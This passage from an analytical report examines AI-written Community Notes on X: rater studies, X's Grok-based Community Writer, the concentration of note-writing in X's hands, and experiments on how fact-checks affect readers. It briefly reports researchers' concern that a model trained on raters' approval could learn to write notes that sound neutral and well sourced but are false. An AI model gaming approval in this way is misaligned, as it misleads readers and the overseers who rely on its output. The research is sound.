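To remove this effect, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only raters who had judged every note on a post. The model's notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a real but modest advantage for the model. When the same person rated a model's note and a human's note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71.0% of the time, the model's was higher 15.8% of the time, and the human's was higher 13.2% of the time.

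Raters more often praised the model's notes for good sources and less often called them biased or speculative. The model did best on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful, and showed little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

The model's main weakness was writing unnecessary notes. Raters called the note unnecessary in 36.6% of the less favourable ratings of the model's notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes. Often the model had mistaken a joke, satire or an opinion for a factual claim, even though its designers had added a step to prevent this. Moderation models make the same mistake, but here the raters could stop the note from appearing.

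Ratings measure how helpful people find a note, not whether it is accurate. Columbia Journalism Review found numerous AI-written notes that were wrong or lacked crucial context. One described a September 2025 incident as happening "after Trump's presidency ended", apparently because the bot lacked information about his second term. Raters kept the notes in the magazine's examples from appearing, but a subtler error would be harder for them to spot.

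### A lead that depends on the comparison

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the American think tank R Street Institute, appears to reach the opposite result on how often notes are shown. From September 2025 to March 2026, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, 7.4% of the total. X showed 18.0% of the AI notes, compared with 8.9% of human notes.

The two studies are compatible because they compared notes on different sets of posts. R Street compared the AI notes with every human note on X, including notes on posts that few people saw or wanted corrected. Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, and found that X showed 18% of the human notes too. So the gap R Street found may be largely due to AI writers working on posts that users have already asked about.

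R Street also looked at only the notes that raters had finally accepted or rejected. Of these, raters accepted 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones. But these figures imply that only about 20% of AI notes and 13% of human notes received a final decision. The report suggests that steering raters towards the more successful writers could nearly double the number of corrections people see. This assumes that the undecided notes are as good as the decided ones, but they may be on more obscure or more contested posts.

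### X's own note writer

Miller and colleagues describe X's Community Writer, the most productive AI writer, which runs through several accounts. It predicts which posts could get an approved note, then drafts notes with Grok 4.20 and with a version of Grok that X trained further on data about which notes people had found helpful. Other models reject weak drafts. Once raters can see a note, another program monitors the ratings and can withdraw the note after as few as three if it looks likely to fail.

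The system is selective. The company reports that in June 2026 the system drafted about 240,000 notes, submitted about 40,000 and had about 3,600 approved. The table gives its share of all Community Notes activity that month.

| | Community Writer's share |
|---|---|
| Notes proposed | 41% |
| Notes shown | 52% |
| Views of shown notes | 55% |
| Raters' ratings used | 22% |

X showed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than just before it admitted AI writers a year earlier. Among posts with a visible note, 42% had only AI-written notes, and Miller and colleagues infer that AI writers cover posts that people would not have reached. But some of these posts would probably have had human notes otherwise, because the Community Writer often wrote a note first and volunteers have little reason to add another when they see a decent one.

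Li, De and colleagues foresaw that a model trained on raters' approval could learn to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong. They also worried that a flood of AI notes would overwhelm the raters and discourage human writers. The raters don't seem worse off so far. The share of notes still waiting for enough ratings, 88%, has hardly changed in three years, according to DiResta (2026), writing in *Briefing* with two journalists from Indicator.

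In May, Indicator had found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes. It described the people behind them as hobbyists and researchers, but the article reports that X operated most of the important ones. In September, six accounts running the Community Writer produced more than 90% of AI-written notes and 55% of all notes that raters approved. Community Notes was meant to take decisions about misinformation away from the company, and DiResta and the journalists argue that X has regained much of that power.

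Miller and colleagues answer that the Community Writer uses the same public interface as every other AI writer, faces the same limits and still needs human approval. X has also published the bot's code. But X, unlike outsiders, can run Grok and search posts on X without paying for access. Those posts are among the sources that notes cite most often. X also prohibits developers from using its content to train foundation models, so a competitor may not be able to copy the specially trained Grok. About 9% of the Community Writer's notes win approval, roughly the same rate as for other leading bots, which suggests that X dominates mainly because its bot writes more notes.

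DiResta describes the difficulties of building a fact-checking bot in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). The bot drafts notes on American election rumours, and DiResta approves each one before submitting it. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so the bot often has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats what an official has already published.

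A good note may also fail to win approval. After the Los Angeles mayoral election, a rumour spread that officials had rigged the count against one candidate, Spencer Pratt. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement disputed it, and both people and bots proposed notes, but none appeared. This seems to be a general problem with heated political claims. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that two weeks before the midterms, NewsGuard found that Community Notes had left 93.1% of false election claims uncorrected, even though AI writers had been proposing notes for more than a year.

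### What corrections do to readers

In an early experiment, DeVerna and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true, and found that a model's fact-checks could worsen people's judgement. On average, however, the model's fact-checks made no significant difference to how well people told true headlines from false ones. Fact-checks by people widened the gap between belief in true and in false headlines by 18 percentage points. The experiment used ChatGPT 3.5, so its findings about the model are best treated as historical.

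Most of that gain came from people believing more of the true headlines. ChatGPT, however, labelled only three of the 20 true headlines true. It labelled four false and gave uncertain answers on the other 13. Belief in the four it labelled false fell by almost 13 points. Belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when its answer was uncertain, perhaps because readers took the uncertainty as a sign that the story might be true. Newer models can search for the facts, but the experiment still shows the value of confirming true claims, which Community Notes does not do publicly.

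Later experiments are more encouraging. In the survey by Renault and colleagues, model-written fact-checks improved beliefs about as much as professional ones usually do. The LSE USAPP blog (2025), a London School of Economics site about American politics, describes a test in which 1,450 Republicans used a simulated social media feed. The feed contained invented posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, most of which were false. The researcher concluded that AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement with such posts.

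*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) describes the experiment most like a comment thread. Participants rated how strongly they believed a statement about immigration, inflation, fuel or overpopulation and gave their reasons. They then read a few other people's answers and rated the statement again. When one of the answers came from a language model, beliefs moved towards the truth, although nobody had a conversation with the model. But the participants had to read the answers, while most people in a real thread never see the bot's reply. An experiment on a live comment section would have to measure both how many people read the correction and how it affects them.

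Corrections have less effect on the person who made the claim. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, people whose posts had received a fact-checking note kept posting misleading content at about the same rate, though their later posts drew fewer replies, mostly in the first week.

Community Notes limit the spread of the posts they are attached to. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another in which notes about doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) describes the overall effect as moderate and warns that it may come too late to be decisive.

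### Answering or removing?

Wrongly correcting a comment usually does less harm than wrongly removing it. The hypothetical system that reads 100,000 comments a day wrongly flags 4,950 acceptable ones. If it deletes them, the people who wrote them may never learn why. If it replies instead, those people get a needless correction, but their comments stay up and they can argue back. A false correction can still lead readers to doubt something true, and people would soon ignore a bot that posted thousands of corrections to jokes. A bot that replies only when a user asks avoids most of these errors but also misses claims that nobody questions.

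Removal has a clear advantage in speed and reach when it happens early. Suppose 1,000 people will read a false comment, and 600 read it before anyone acts. Deleting it at that point protects the other 400. A visible correction might reduce agreement with the claim among those 400 by about a quarter, roughly the effect in one of Twitter's own surveys of notes. That would reduce agreement among all 1,000 readers by only about 10%. If the correction appeared after the first 100 readers, the reduction would be about 23%, more than twice as large, though even that may not be enough on the night of a flood.

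These figures also assume that everyone who reads the comment sees the correction, which is rarely true of Grok's replies. A newspaper could show the correction to more readers by pinning its reply directly beneath the comment. It could also reuse one reviewed answer under every comment that spreads the claim, if the system can tell those comments from comments that correct it.

Both methods depend on whoever runs the model. X owns the platform, Grok and the leading note writer, and according to The Straits Times its owner, Elon Musk, has promoted some of the false election claims that went without notes. Raters can block a bad note, but nobody votes on Grok's replies before they appear. Survey participants also reacted to Grok's fact-checks along party lines when they knew the source, so a sound answer may persuade fewer people if they distrust the model's owner.

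Removing a false claim gives a company at least as much power as answering it, and outsiders can inspect less of what the company does. Because Grok's replies, the notes and the ratings are public, researchers could compare Grok's verdicts with those of fact-checkers and count how many notes came from a few AI accounts. The public data did not show who ran those accounts, which became known only when X disclosed it. Nobody outside Meta can make even these checks on the comments Meta deletes.
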